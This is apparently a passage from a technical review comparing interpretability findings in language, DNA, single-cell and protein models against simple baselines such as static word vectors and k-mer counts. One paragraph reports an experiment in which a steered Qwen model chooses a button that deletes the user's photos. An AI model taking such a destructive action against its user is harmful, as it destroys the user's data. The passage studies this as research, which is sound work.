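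The static vectors show that word associations in general are enough to support much of the decoding. Barenholtz calls the entity vectors an existence proof. A probe score that static vectors can also reach is therefore not enough to show that a language model goes beyond such associations. Averaged word vectors may also be too weak a baseline, since they ignore word order and context.

Barenholtz warns against reading the comparison as one between Llama-2 and a model of equal capacity. GloVe was trained on 6 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. The entity vectors have an advantage over Llama-2, because Barenholtz tells the probe which entity each name refers to, while Llama-2 has to infer this from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. A matched baseline would need the same training text and vector length as Llama-2, and would have to identify each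 entity from its name. Barenholtz also didn't test a transformer with random weights, so the results don't separate the effect of training the upper layers from that of random mixing.

Other claims about space and time would benefit from even a simple baseline. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, put presidential speeches in approximate date order by projecting their embeddings onto the difference between early and late speeches. On newspaper articles, the method worked between known dates but not beyond them. They acknowledge that changing topics and jargon could explain the signal, but they don't compare it with static vectors. One of their longitude tests used inputs that name the country, such as "Manhattan, United States".

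Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Their probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly, but the sentence names the relation, so a word lookup could do the same. They also reduced the activations to a few dimensions and found that the direction for "above and right" was close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "right". Averaged word vectors would show much the same pattern because the phrase contains both words.

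### The pain direction

Barenholtz's third case is about an internal state rather than a fact about the world. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation of pain in 25 open-weight models. Half of the 200 sentences in their main set describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls, which describe fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations or neutral facts. Each sentence ends with "I feel:", as in "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". The pain direction is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for all the controls, after removing the directions along which the controls vary most.

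The direction separated pain from controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on sentences not used to build it. The same method applied to averaged static vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88. On a second set with more rigid wording, the language models scored 0.85 to 0.94 and static vectors 0.77 to 0.80. Simple keyword methods had scored only 0.73 and 0.67, which led an independent review to conclude that the separation was not lexical. The static-vector results show that keyword methods were too weak to test that conclusion.

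The original evidence that the direction was specific to pain was its low cosine similarity to directions for fear (0.12) and negative emotion (0.21). These similarities are low partly because the direction is computed by subtracting the average of the controls, which include fear and negative-emotion sentences. The subtraction removes some of what pain has in common with them.

A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose all negative states share a component n, and pain and each control except the neutral one also have a component of their own, such as p for pain and f for fear. All these components have length 1 and are at right angles. Relative to neutral sentences, pain is n + p and fear is n + f, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Three of the five controls contain n, so subtracting the average of all five removes three-fifths of n from the pain direction, along with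 a fifth of f. The cosine similarity between the pain direction and fear falls to 0.12, even though the representations of pain and fear have not changed.

In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues measured this effect by rebuilding all the directions relative to neutral sentences. Static vectors show nearly the same change.

| Cosine similarity to the pain direction | Language models, controls subtracted | Language models, neutral subtracted | GloVe, controls subtracted | GloVe, neutral subtracted |
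|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Negative emotion | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

The language models still pass some tests that static vectors fail. In every language model, the pain direction separates pain from intense positive experiences, while the AUC for static vectors is only 0.66 to 0.71. The directions from the two sentence sets have an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in the language models, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for static vectors.

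Tagliabue and colleagues respond to the static baseline mainly with 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults, rejects or manipulates the model; in others, they describe their own suffering. The language models' activations were on average 1.03 standard deviations further along the pain direction when the model was the target. With four sets of static vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. An average of word vectors contains little information about who is insulting whom, so this is good evidence that the models' result depends on context.

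This result is weaker evidence that the direction represents the model's own pain. Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant said every line and the user was about to reply, and the difference was still 0.98. The difference also persisted when they told the model it was a nurse or a talking teapot. The direction may therefore track the situation of whoever speaks next, which would help predict the tone of the reply. Users' descriptions of their own physical pain, such as a broken arm, scored lowest of all 21 categories, below casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues say their results don't settle whose state the direction represents.

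### Emotions in stories that never name them

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. They told Claude not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms. They then averaged Claude's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions to get one direction per emotion. They banned the names and synonyms so that these directions would capture emotion concepts rather than emotion words.

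Since the original stories are not public, Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written from the same prompt, covering 12 emotions. On new topics, static vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. The static vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Directions built only from the static vectors of the twelve emotion words were right 28% to 33% of the time.

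Banning a word evidently leaves many of the words that usually appear with it. A story about desperation can mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who left without using the word "desperate". Removing every comment with an emotion word from a collection of Reddit comments lowered the AUC by only about 0.01. Claude has no matching score on Barenholtz's stories, so we can't tell from this experiment how much Claude's activations add beyond word vectors.

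Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a test whose result is harder to explain by vocabulary. They gave Claude the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous. The activation along the emotion directions changed with the dose. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors can't reproduce this kind of result.

### Changing the activations

Static vectors also cannot replace experiments that change a model's activations and observe its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a direction correlated at 0.85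 with how well that direction had predicted Claude's preferences beforehand. This is strong evidence that the directions affect Claude's choices, whatever role word associations played in forming the directions.

The results for pain are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to engage with questions about its own state, then offered it a button that deleted the user's photos and another that did nothing. It chose deletion 75% of the time with the pain direction added, 13% with random directions and never without steering. But when asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Without steering, the model also never chose deletion in 560 trials that followed hostile conversations, which activate the direction themselves. Removing the direction from the weights had no visible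 effect on replies to hostile users in 24 of the 25 models, though those models had shown no distress to begin with. Adding the direction clearly changes behaviour, but these tests give little evidence that the direction affects behaviour when it is active without steering.

Gurnee and Tegmark changed the decade that Llama-2-7B predicted for a famous song, film and book by fixing the activation of a single neuron. Switching off one location-related neuron made the model worse at predicting words such as "Europe", and switching off another made it worse at predicting climate codes. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on the spatial representations of two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, which affected next-word prediction and performance on a geographic task.

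*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes one of these interventions, in which Chen and colleagues pushed a city's activation towards or away from the position that matched its true coordinates, then asked the model which country the city was in. Pushing it away clearly reduced accuracy, while pushing it closer helped only slightly. The 2025 paper argues that they should have measured changes in the probability of each answer rather than agreement with the facts. The test is also limited because naming the right country doesn't require coordinates. The experiment shows that the models use geographic information, but this could be the coarse country membership that static vectors already contain.

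## Simple input statistics against DNA, protein and single-cell models

A baseline for DNA can be as simple as counting short runs of letters in the sequence, without the large corpus that static word vectors need. Such baselines matter more in biology than in language because researchers cannot spot a trivial explanation by reading a genome, whereas anyone can see that a feature for "Stark" merely detects a word.

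### Cutting DNA into tokens

DNA is a string of the bases A, C, G and T, with no spaces to guide a tokenizer. A k-mer is a run of k consecutive bases. The table shows four ways to cut the sequence GATTACAGC, with k = 3, before and after deleting its first base. The byte-pair row assumes a vocabulary in which TTA and CAG are the longest units that fit.

| Scheme | Tokens | Tokens without the first base |
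|---|---|---|
| Single bases | G A T T A C A G C | A T T A C A G C |
| Overlapping 3-mers | GAT ATT TTA TAC ACA CAG AGC | ATT TTA TAC ACA CAG AGC |
| Non-overlapping 3-mers | GAT TAC AGC | ATT ACA G C |
| Byte-pair units | G A TTA CAG C | A TTA CAG C |

Non-overlapping k-mers make the sequence about k times shorter, but deleting one base changes every token after it. *DNABERT-2* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes training inefficient, because the model has to learn that two very different lists of tokens describe nearly the same DNA. Its model uses 4,096 byte-pair units, which shorten sequences about fivefold.

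Overlapping k-mers have a different problem. Many DNA models learn by predicting masked tokens, and the neighbours of a masked k-mer contain most of its bases. If TAC is masked in the second row, TTA on its left supplies "TA" and ACA on its right supplies "AC", so TAC is the only possible answer. In general, if the nearest visible tokens are l places to the left and r places to the right, the number of k-mers that could fill the gap is

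4^min(l, r, k, max(0, l + r − k)).

In the example, l = r = 1 and k = 3, so the exponent is 0 and one option remains. If a developer masks each token independently with 15% probability, both immediate neighbours are visible 72% of the time.

The original DNABERT, from 2021, masked k tokens in a row to prevent this, but that helps little. For every token in such a run, l + r = k + 1, so the exponent in the formula is 1. With 6-mers, the model chooses among 4 options instead of 4,096, and one hidden base determines all six masked tokens. High accuracy on masked tokens is therefore poor evidence that such a model has learned much about DNA.

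Overlapping k-mers also make the right encoder-only baseline easy to identify. Without position vectors, the average of the layer-0 vectors over a sequence is Σ_j p_j v_j, where p_j is the frequency of k-mer j and v_j is its embedding. A linear probe on that average is therefore a linear function of k-mer frequencies.

### What DNA models add to 6-mer counts

Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, tested five frozen DNA models on 57 classification datasets, including some for recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins. Their baseline records how often each of the 4,096 possible 6-mers (runs of six bases) occurs in a sequence, but not where. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on these frequencies, on each model's final-layer activations averaged over the sequence, and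 on both together. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Datasets where 6-mers beat the model | Mean change in MCC from adding the model to the 6-mers | Datasets improved by adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 13 | +0.072 | 46 |
| Caduceus | 26 | +0.022 | 35 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 | −0.016 | 18 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 | −0.034 | 18 |
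| Evo2 (1 billion parameters) | 52 | −0.075 | 8 |

The combined test resembles conditional probing, so the negative numbers reflect the classifier's limits, not lost information. A random forest considers only a random subset of its inputs at each split, so adding hundreds of unhelpful inputs can make it consider the useful frequencies less often. NTv3's advantage doesn't depend on this limitation, since it also beat the 6-mers by 0.096 with a linear probe.

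The tokenizer doesn't explain the ranking. Caduceus, HyenaDNA and Evo2 all read single bases, yet they came second, third and last. Evo2's result may understate what the model contains, because Civale and colleagues examined only final layers. Taking the maximum over positions instead of the average raised Evo2's mean score from 0.245 to 0.295.

Civale and colleagues also measured how well a linear map could predict each model's activations from the 6-mer frequencies. The median R² was 0.75 for HyenaDNA and 0.51 for NTv3, but below 0.2 for DNABERT-2 and Evo2. The two models with the lowest R² were also the worst classifiers, so whatever else their activations contain helped little with these tasks.

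A more direct test rearranges each sequence while keeping its 6-mer counts. If each 5-mer is a dot and each 6-mer in the sequence is an arrow from its first five bases to its last five, any route that follows every arrow exactly once spells a sequence with the same counts. Retrained linear probes scored 0.079 lower on the rearranged sequences for NTv3, 0.030 lower for HyenaDNA and 0.013 lower for DNABERT-2. The activations of NTv3 and HyenaDNA evidently contain useful information about order that the counts lack, although adding HyenaDNA's activations to the counts did not improve the average score.

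These results don't show how much of NTv3's advantage comes from training. Random layers can also respond to order, as untrained LSTMs did when words were reordered, so an NTv3 with random weights would be a valuable control. A better baseline might also narrow the gap. NTv3 beat the best k-mer counts on every dataset of splice sites, the points where a cell cuts and rejoins the copy of a gene, but if the site is always at the same position in the input, a classifier that records the base at each position might also do well. Civale and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried position-aware baselines.

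### Changing the tokenizer

In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) trained 15 BERT models with the same architecture and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained five on Wikipedia text split into byte-pair units, five on plant genomes split into byte-pair units, and five on plant genomes split into non-overlapping 6-mers. Within each group, the models received the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

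A uniform guess among 4,096 tokens has 12 bits of uncertainty. The text models' predictions differed from a uniform guess by more than 10 bits and the byte-pair DNA models' by about 3. The 6-mer models' predictions differed by less than 1 bit, so they were close to guessing. The difference between the two DNA groups need not reflect anything learned from context. If byte-pair units vary more in frequency than 6-mers, a model that used only those frequencies would do better than a uniform guess.

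Rochkoulets and colleagues also estimated Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight. It was concentrated in the transformer layers in the text models, but in the embedding layers in the DNA models with either tokenizer. They suggest that the DNA models depend on which tokens are present and make little use of relations between them. That would help explain why composition baselines are competitive, but the evidence is indirect. These models are small, with 90 million parameters and about 5 billion training tokens, whereas NTv3 was trained on about 9 trillion bases.

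*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compares published DNA models instead of training new ones. It applies linear probes to 40 frozen models across 100 tasks and identifies 11 pairs with different tokenizers but the same type of architecture and training data. In five pairs of encoder models trained on many species, the difference between byte-pair units and k-mers was between −0.005 and +0.015 MCC. In the only decoder pair, byte-pair units led by 0.032. Single bases beat byte-pair units by 0.033 and 0.038 in two pairs trained on human DNA.

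The eleven pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because some models appear in more than one pair. Both wins for single-base tokens come from one model, MutBERT, and may be due to something other than its tokenizer. Two of the five encoder comparisons use Genomics-FM as the k-mer model, although the paper elsewhere lists its tokenizer as a mixture of k-mers and byte-pair units. Paired models can also differ in vocabulary, length of training and, by a factor of two, size. Ledneva and colleagues therefore describe the differences as associated with the tokenizer, not caused by it. The choice of training data can matter more than the tokenizer, since models trained on many species outscored one trained only on microbes by about 0.084.

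### Motif tokens and their attribution

Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. *DNAMotifTokenizer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a tokenizer vocabulary from 827 motif sequences in a public database, all 64 possible 3-mers, single bases and a few special tokens. The tokenizer scans from left to right, uses a motif wherever one fits and otherwise falls back on 3-mers or single bases.

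Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a BERT model on input containing motif and k-mer tokens, then fine-tuned it to classify accessible DNA regions by which of three brain cell types they came from. They then applied integrated gradients, an attribution method that sums gradients as the input moves from a neutral baseline to its actual value. Most of the tokens with high average attribution were motifs, while the k-mer tokens stayed near zero. They present this as evidence that motif tokens make the model interpretable.

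The tokenizer alone could produce much of this pattern. Motifs make up 827 of the 896 ordinary tokens, so about 92% of the top tokens would be motifs even if attribution were random. Motif tokens are also longer, and an eight-base token specifies far more of the sequence than a 3-mer. Many motif tokens are probably rare, and averages over few occurrences tend to be more extreme.

Researchers could test these explanations by training a new model with a vocabulary of scrambled motifs and comparing attribution per base for scrambled and real motifs. Each scrambled motif would keep the original's length and bases but in a shuffled order, ideally one that is about as common in the genome. If scrambled motifs scored as high as real ones, the original finding would reflect how the tokenizer divides the sequence. If real motifs scored higher, the model would have learned something about them beyond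 their length and frequency.

Some high-scoring motifs, such as SOX motifs in microglia, matched those that an earlier study had found to be unusually common in the same cell types. Length alone wouldn't produce that match, but a linear classifier on token counts might, since the motifs' frequencies differ between the cell types. The motif tokenizer had the best average on three of five benchmarks, but it beat the best byte-pair tokenizer by at most 0.007 MCC on those and lost on the other two, so real motifs gave the model little measurable advantage.

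### How a cell enters a model

Single-cell models take measurements of gene activity as input. For each cell, an experiment counts the RNA molecules it detects from each of roughly 20,000 genes, and most counts are zero. The input encoder must represent both the gene and the size of its count. scGPT sorts a cell's nonzero counts into 50 bins, then adds a vector for the binned value to a vector for the gene. Geneformer lists genes in order of their activity relative to a typical level and has no value vectors. A model called State takes its initial gene vectors from a pretrained protein model, so they contain biological information before State is trained.

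Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, tested how much expression values matter. About two-thirds of the nonzero counts in their data were a single molecule. scGPT splits ties between bins at random, so a count of one can land in almost any bin. They clamped every detected gene to the same value and retrained the probes. On a scale where the original input scores 100% and swapping gene identities scores 0%, the clamped input scored 98% for scGPT and scFoundation and 100% for Geneformer at identifying cell types.

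A plain list of detected genes is therefore a natural baseline. Zhang and colleagues compressed such lists with principal component analysis and used them to identify cell types, alongside activations from scGPT and from smaller transformers they had trained. The scores are macro-F1, and the two columns use different datasets.

| Input to the classifier | Data for the small transformers | Data for scGPT |
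|---|---|---|
| Compressed list of detected genes | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Trained model | 0.64–0.66 | 0.81 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.44 | – |
| Random projection of the list | 0.45 | – |

The small transformers were worse at identifying cell types than their input list alone, while scGPT did considerably better. Success at this task can therefore reflect very different contributions from two models with similar inputs.

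Zhang and colleagues also approximated the models' predictions of masked values with a formula that adds a fixed offset for each gene to a weighted sum of three numbers calculated from the whole cell. For the small transformers, the formula reproduced 80% of the variation in predictions beyond each gene's average, which was 95% of the agreement between separately trained copies. Most of what the three numbers added came from the number of detected genes, which depends partly on how thoroughly the experiment sampled the cell. For scGPT, the three numbers explained only 47% of the variation left after the offsets, and cell type mattered more.

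Their test of integrated gradients is also relevant to the motif tokens. In models that add a gene vector g to a value vector v, the method gives the two parts the scores

(g − g₀) · G and (v − v₀) · G,

where g₀ and v₀ are the baselines and G is the average gradient along the path. Both parts share the same G, so a vector that lies further from its baseline can get a larger score whether or not it carries information. Zhang and colleagues trained control models in which gene identities were random on every pass and could not help with any prediction. Gene identity still received 75% to 95% of the attribution. In scGPT its share is 68% to 82%, which therefore reveals nothing about how much scGPT uses gene identity.

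### Attention as a map of gene regulation

Researchers have used attention between gene tokens to infer which genes regulate which others. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this against experiments that suppressed one gene at a time in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. For each of 280 suppressed genes, Kendiukhov ranked all other genes by Geneformer's attention between them and the suppressed gene. This ranking identified the genes whose activity changed with an AUROC of 0.704. Ranking the genes by how closely their activity correlated with the suppressed gene's, without any neural network, gave 0.703.

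Both did worse than three statistics that don't depend on which gene the experiment suppressed. Ranking genes by their variance, their average activity or how often they go undetected gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.88. Some genes respond to many interventions, or vary enough that changes are easy to detect, so a ranking can score well by putting them near the top every time. A classifier using all three statistics reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. The test included almost 560,000 gene pairs, so a small sample can't explain the lack of improvement.

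Attention doesn't always follow co-expression, despite the paper's title. In RPE1 retinal cells, attention scored 0.747 and correlation 0.658. In K562 experiments that activated genes instead of suppressing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. Gene-level statistics generally outperform both; variance alone scored 0.866 in RPE1. Kendiukhov points out that predicting the effects of an intervention doesn't identify direct regulation, because one gene can affect another through intermediates.

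Kendiukhov also switched off the attention heads that best matched a database of known regulatory pairs. Switching off the top 50 lowered the K562 score from 0.704 to 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. These heads are apparently no more important for this task than others.

Zhang and colleagues explain how an attention head can appear to capture gene regulation. They split each head's attention into an overall level for each gene and a remainder specific to the pair. The overall levels separated known regulatory pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of up to 0.80, but the remainder performed near chance. Well-studied regulators appear in many of the database's pairs, so a method can score highly just by favouring them. Using only the number of database entries for each gene gave an AUROC of 0.996.

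### Gene vectors, SAE features and a protein model

scGPT's table of gene vectors raises the same question as a language model's word embeddings. Zhang and colleagues used similarity between vectors to predict whether two genes share a biological function or pathway. For comparison, they recorded how much more often than chance each pair of genes appears in the same cells and factorized the resulting matrix, much as one can compute static word vectors from a corpus. This gave AUROCs of 0.602 for functions and 0.653 for pathways, against 0.595 and 0.643 for scGPT's table. Counting which genes occur together is thus enough to match the learned vectors on this test.

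The same study trained SAEs on two of scGPT's layers. The top genes were enriched for known functions or pathways in 40% of SAE features at one layer and 35% at the other. Random directions in the same activations, with negative values set to zero, scored higher, at 43% and 51%. Fewer than 5% of SAE features reappeared when Zhang and colleagues trained a second SAE. As with the partly random SAEs on language models, these results reflect a weakness in the evaluation and don't show that scGPT learned nothing.

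For proteins, randomizing the network gives a result more favourable to the learned model. In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a protein language model whose tokens are single amino acids, and on a copy with shuffled weights. Many features from the trained model matched database annotations such as binding sites and structural domains. The shuffled copy produced features for individual amino acids but not for these more complex properties.

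A single amino acid, unlike many words, carries little information by itself, so detecting individual tokens helps little here, as in chess. Training clearly matters, but the control doesn't establish how complex the learned features are. Proteins with the same annotation often have similar sequences, so a search for short shared sequences might find some of the same sites without a neural network.

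## Number representations under different tokenizations and training data

The possible sources of a finding are easier to separate for numbers than for genes or proteins, because researchers can choose how a tokenizer splits a number, count how often each number occurs in the training text, and check a probe's answers by arithmetic. Language models' number embeddings are well known to follow patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

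### Finding periods in an embedding table

The tokenizer of Llama 3, a family of open models that Meta released in 2024, has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. Its embedding table therefore contains N = 1,000 number vectors, e(0) to e(999), which one can treat as a signal that varies with n. The discrete Fourier transform measures how strongly this signal repeats at each frequency ν:

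F_ν = (1/√N) Σ_n e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), with ν = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on.

The factor exp(−2πiνn) is a complex number of magnitude 1 that rotates by a fraction ν of a full circle each time n increases by one. Parts of the signal with frequency ν add up, and the rest cancel. The power at ν is ‖F_ν‖², and a peak at ν = 1/T means the embeddings contain a pattern of period T.

Suppose there are only eight numbers, with one-dimensional embeddings 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2. At ν = 1/2 the factors alternate between 1 and −1, so the sum is −8 and the power is (−8)²/8 = 8. At ν = 1/4 the factors repeat 1, −i, −1, i. Successive odd numbers contribute −2i and 2i, which cancel, so the power is 0. The peak at ν = 1/2, which is period 2, reflects the difference between odd and even numbers.

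*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The period of 2.5 fits the same decimal pattern because its frequency is 4/10, and a signal that repeats every ten numbers can have power at any multiple of 1/10.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition and filtered the outputs of its layers. Removing fast oscillations from the attention outputs lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 78.4%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Removing slow oscillations from the feed-forward outputs lowered accuracy to 35.9%, and the wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. The slow oscillations apparently give the approximate size of the sum, and the fast ones give its last digit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*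 (2025) also reports neurons with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and finds that 10 is the most common period in the model's output scores.

### The same peaks without a model

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed this transform for many more systems. Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 appeared in large transformers, in language models with other architectures, and in GloVe and fastText word vectors. They also appeared in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write 20 and 50 more often than 23 and 47, so any method that records how common a token is will pick up a repeating decimal pattern.

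To find out whether the peaks mean more than this in some systems, Fu and colleagues trained their own models of about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of web text, using the Llama 3 tokenizer. They then used logistic regression to predict n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding of n. For T = 10, this is the last digit. They report Cohen's κ as a percentage, where

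κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The table shows κ at T = 10 for two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are modern recurrent networks.

| Architecture | Muon optimizer | AdamW optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | About 0 |

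The LSTM scored at chance even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the Transformer's. The LSTM was trained with AdamW, so the fairer comparison is with the Transformer's score of 72.1, and the gap is still very large. All four networks were trained on the same tokens from the same text, so the differences between their embedding tables must come from the layers above, which determine how training adjusts the table. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

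Word vectors trained on the same text fell in between, with 29.3 for Word2Vec and 27.1 for a method based directly on co-occurrence counts. The raw frequencies were at chance, but that comparison is less informative because they give a probe only one value per number.

The scores also depend on what a linear probe can express. The Transformer trained with Muon scored only 63.5 at T = 5, although a number's last digit determines its remainder modulo 5. A probe for T = 5 must put numbers ending in 3 and 8 in the same class, which may be hard with linear boundaries even when each digit is easy to recognize separately.

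### Why a peak is not enough

Let Φ_T be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T, for a T that divides N. Fu and colleagues state a theorem in two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can predict n mod T better than chance.
- For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

A peak is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The reason is an identity that connects the power to the average embeddings of the classes:

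Φ_T / N = (1/T) Σ_r ‖μ_r − μ‖².

Here μ_r is the average embedding of all numbers with remainder r, and μ is the average over all numbers. The power depends only on how far apart the class averages are, not on how widely the numbers in each class scatter around their average. A wide scatter can make the classes overlap.

One change to the eight-number example can show this. The second row of embeddings below follows the formula 2(n mod 2) + 3⌊n/2⌋, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down.

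| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Embedding that also grows with n | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

The power at period 2 is 8 in both rows. It is still a peak in the second row, where the neighbouring frequency of 3/8 has a power of about 5.3. A linear classifier for two classes on a line can make only one cut. A cut at 1 separates odd from even perfectly in the original row, but in the second row odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and no cut gets more than five of the eight right. With 1,000 numbers and T = 10, the same construction limits accuracy to 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

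The first part of the theorem is slightly too strong. The embeddings −1, 0, −1, 0, 2, 0 for the numbers 0 to 5 have no power at period 2, yet a cut at −0.5 correctly classifies five of the six as odd or even. The statement holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe used in this study. When all class averages are equal, the logistic regression with the lowest loss gives the embedding zero weight, as it did with exclusive-or.

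With many dimensions, a linear probe's success depends largely on the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction. For last digits, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the Transformer. A researcher who looked only at the Fourier spectrum would have concluded that the LSTM represented last digits better.

### What the training text contributes

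Fu and colleagues then kept the Transformer, the tokenizer and the Muon optimizer fixed and removed particular kinds of information from the training data. In some runs they limited which tokens the model could use together, and in others they replaced the numbers.

| Training condition | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text, with a context of 1,024 tokens | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
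| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The Fourier peaks were nearly identical in all ten conditions. The last condition preserves only how common each number is, so frequency alone is enough to produce the peaks. However, the last digit becomes readable only if the model can also learn from what appears near each number in the text.

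That information comes from several sources. A model given one number at a time can still learn which words surround that number, and it scores 45.0. Replacing the numbers with ones from other documents keeps the number sequences realistic but removes their link to the surrounding words, and the score is 28.8. Neither score is close to the one on the original text, so the full result seems to need both sources.

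Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of these models on addition. The model trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. This is weak evidence that readable last digits help with addition, because the random draws also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text.

The frequency of round numbers alone doesn't explain how larger models represent numbers. In the 300-million-parameter models, scores for remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance. But Llama-3-8B scored 99.8 for modulo 3, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 84.4 for modulo 7 and 92.0 for modulo 9. The frequency of round numbers would not make these remainders readable, so larger models have evidently learned more about numbers than how common they are.

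### Tokenization and addition

None of these runs changed the tokenizer, which determines whether a number such as 347 has its own embedding. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) explains that PaLM, early Llama models and Qwen split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. With single-digit tokenization, the last digit is a separate token, so decoding it at that position would not be evidence of learning.

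To test the effect of tokenization, Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from random weights on nothing but addition. In one task, numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split long numbers into groups of three. To add 345,678 and 256,789, for example, a model has to produce two tokens:

- 678 + 789 = 1,467, which gives the token 467 and a carry of 1
- 345 + 256 + 1 = 602, which gives the token 602

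Each output token is c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000, where a_i and b_i are the input tokens in the same position and γ_i is the carry, so the task requires arithmetic modulo 1000. Since 2, 5 and 10 divide 1000, remainders modulo these periods are useful parts of the answer. The models use the same table for input embeddings and for scoring output tokens, so learning to predict remainders directly changes the input vectors. Both optimizers produced sharp peaks at the expected periods and nearly perfect probe scores for T = 2, 5 and 10.

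In the other task, numbers and sums stayed below 1,000, so each was a single token and no sum wrapped around at 1,000. The results depended on the optimizer and the random seed. Muon produced peaks at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, the model learned to add new pairs under one seed but not under the other. Probe scores stayed near chance.

Besides tokenization, the two tasks differ in how easily a model can memorize them. The 3-digit task has only about 500,000 different sums, and each appeared about 1,000 times in training. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained models on 6-digit addition with two tokenizers. The model with three-digit tokens developed the peaks and readable remainders, and the model with six-digit tokens developed neither. This rules out number length as the explanation, but not vocabulary size, because giving every six-digit number its own token requires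 up to a million tokens, each of which appears far less often in training.

Zhou and colleagues had already found that training on single-token addition doesn't produce periodic embeddings. GPT-2-XL, trained from scratch on such sums, reached 94.4% accuracy without them, while the much smaller GPT-2 small reached 54.0%. When the researchers gave GPT-2 small a frozen embedding table from pretraining and trained the other layers from random weights, it reached 100% with all five seeds. Pretraining on ordinary text had produced number embeddings that the addition task did not, and new layers could learn to use them.

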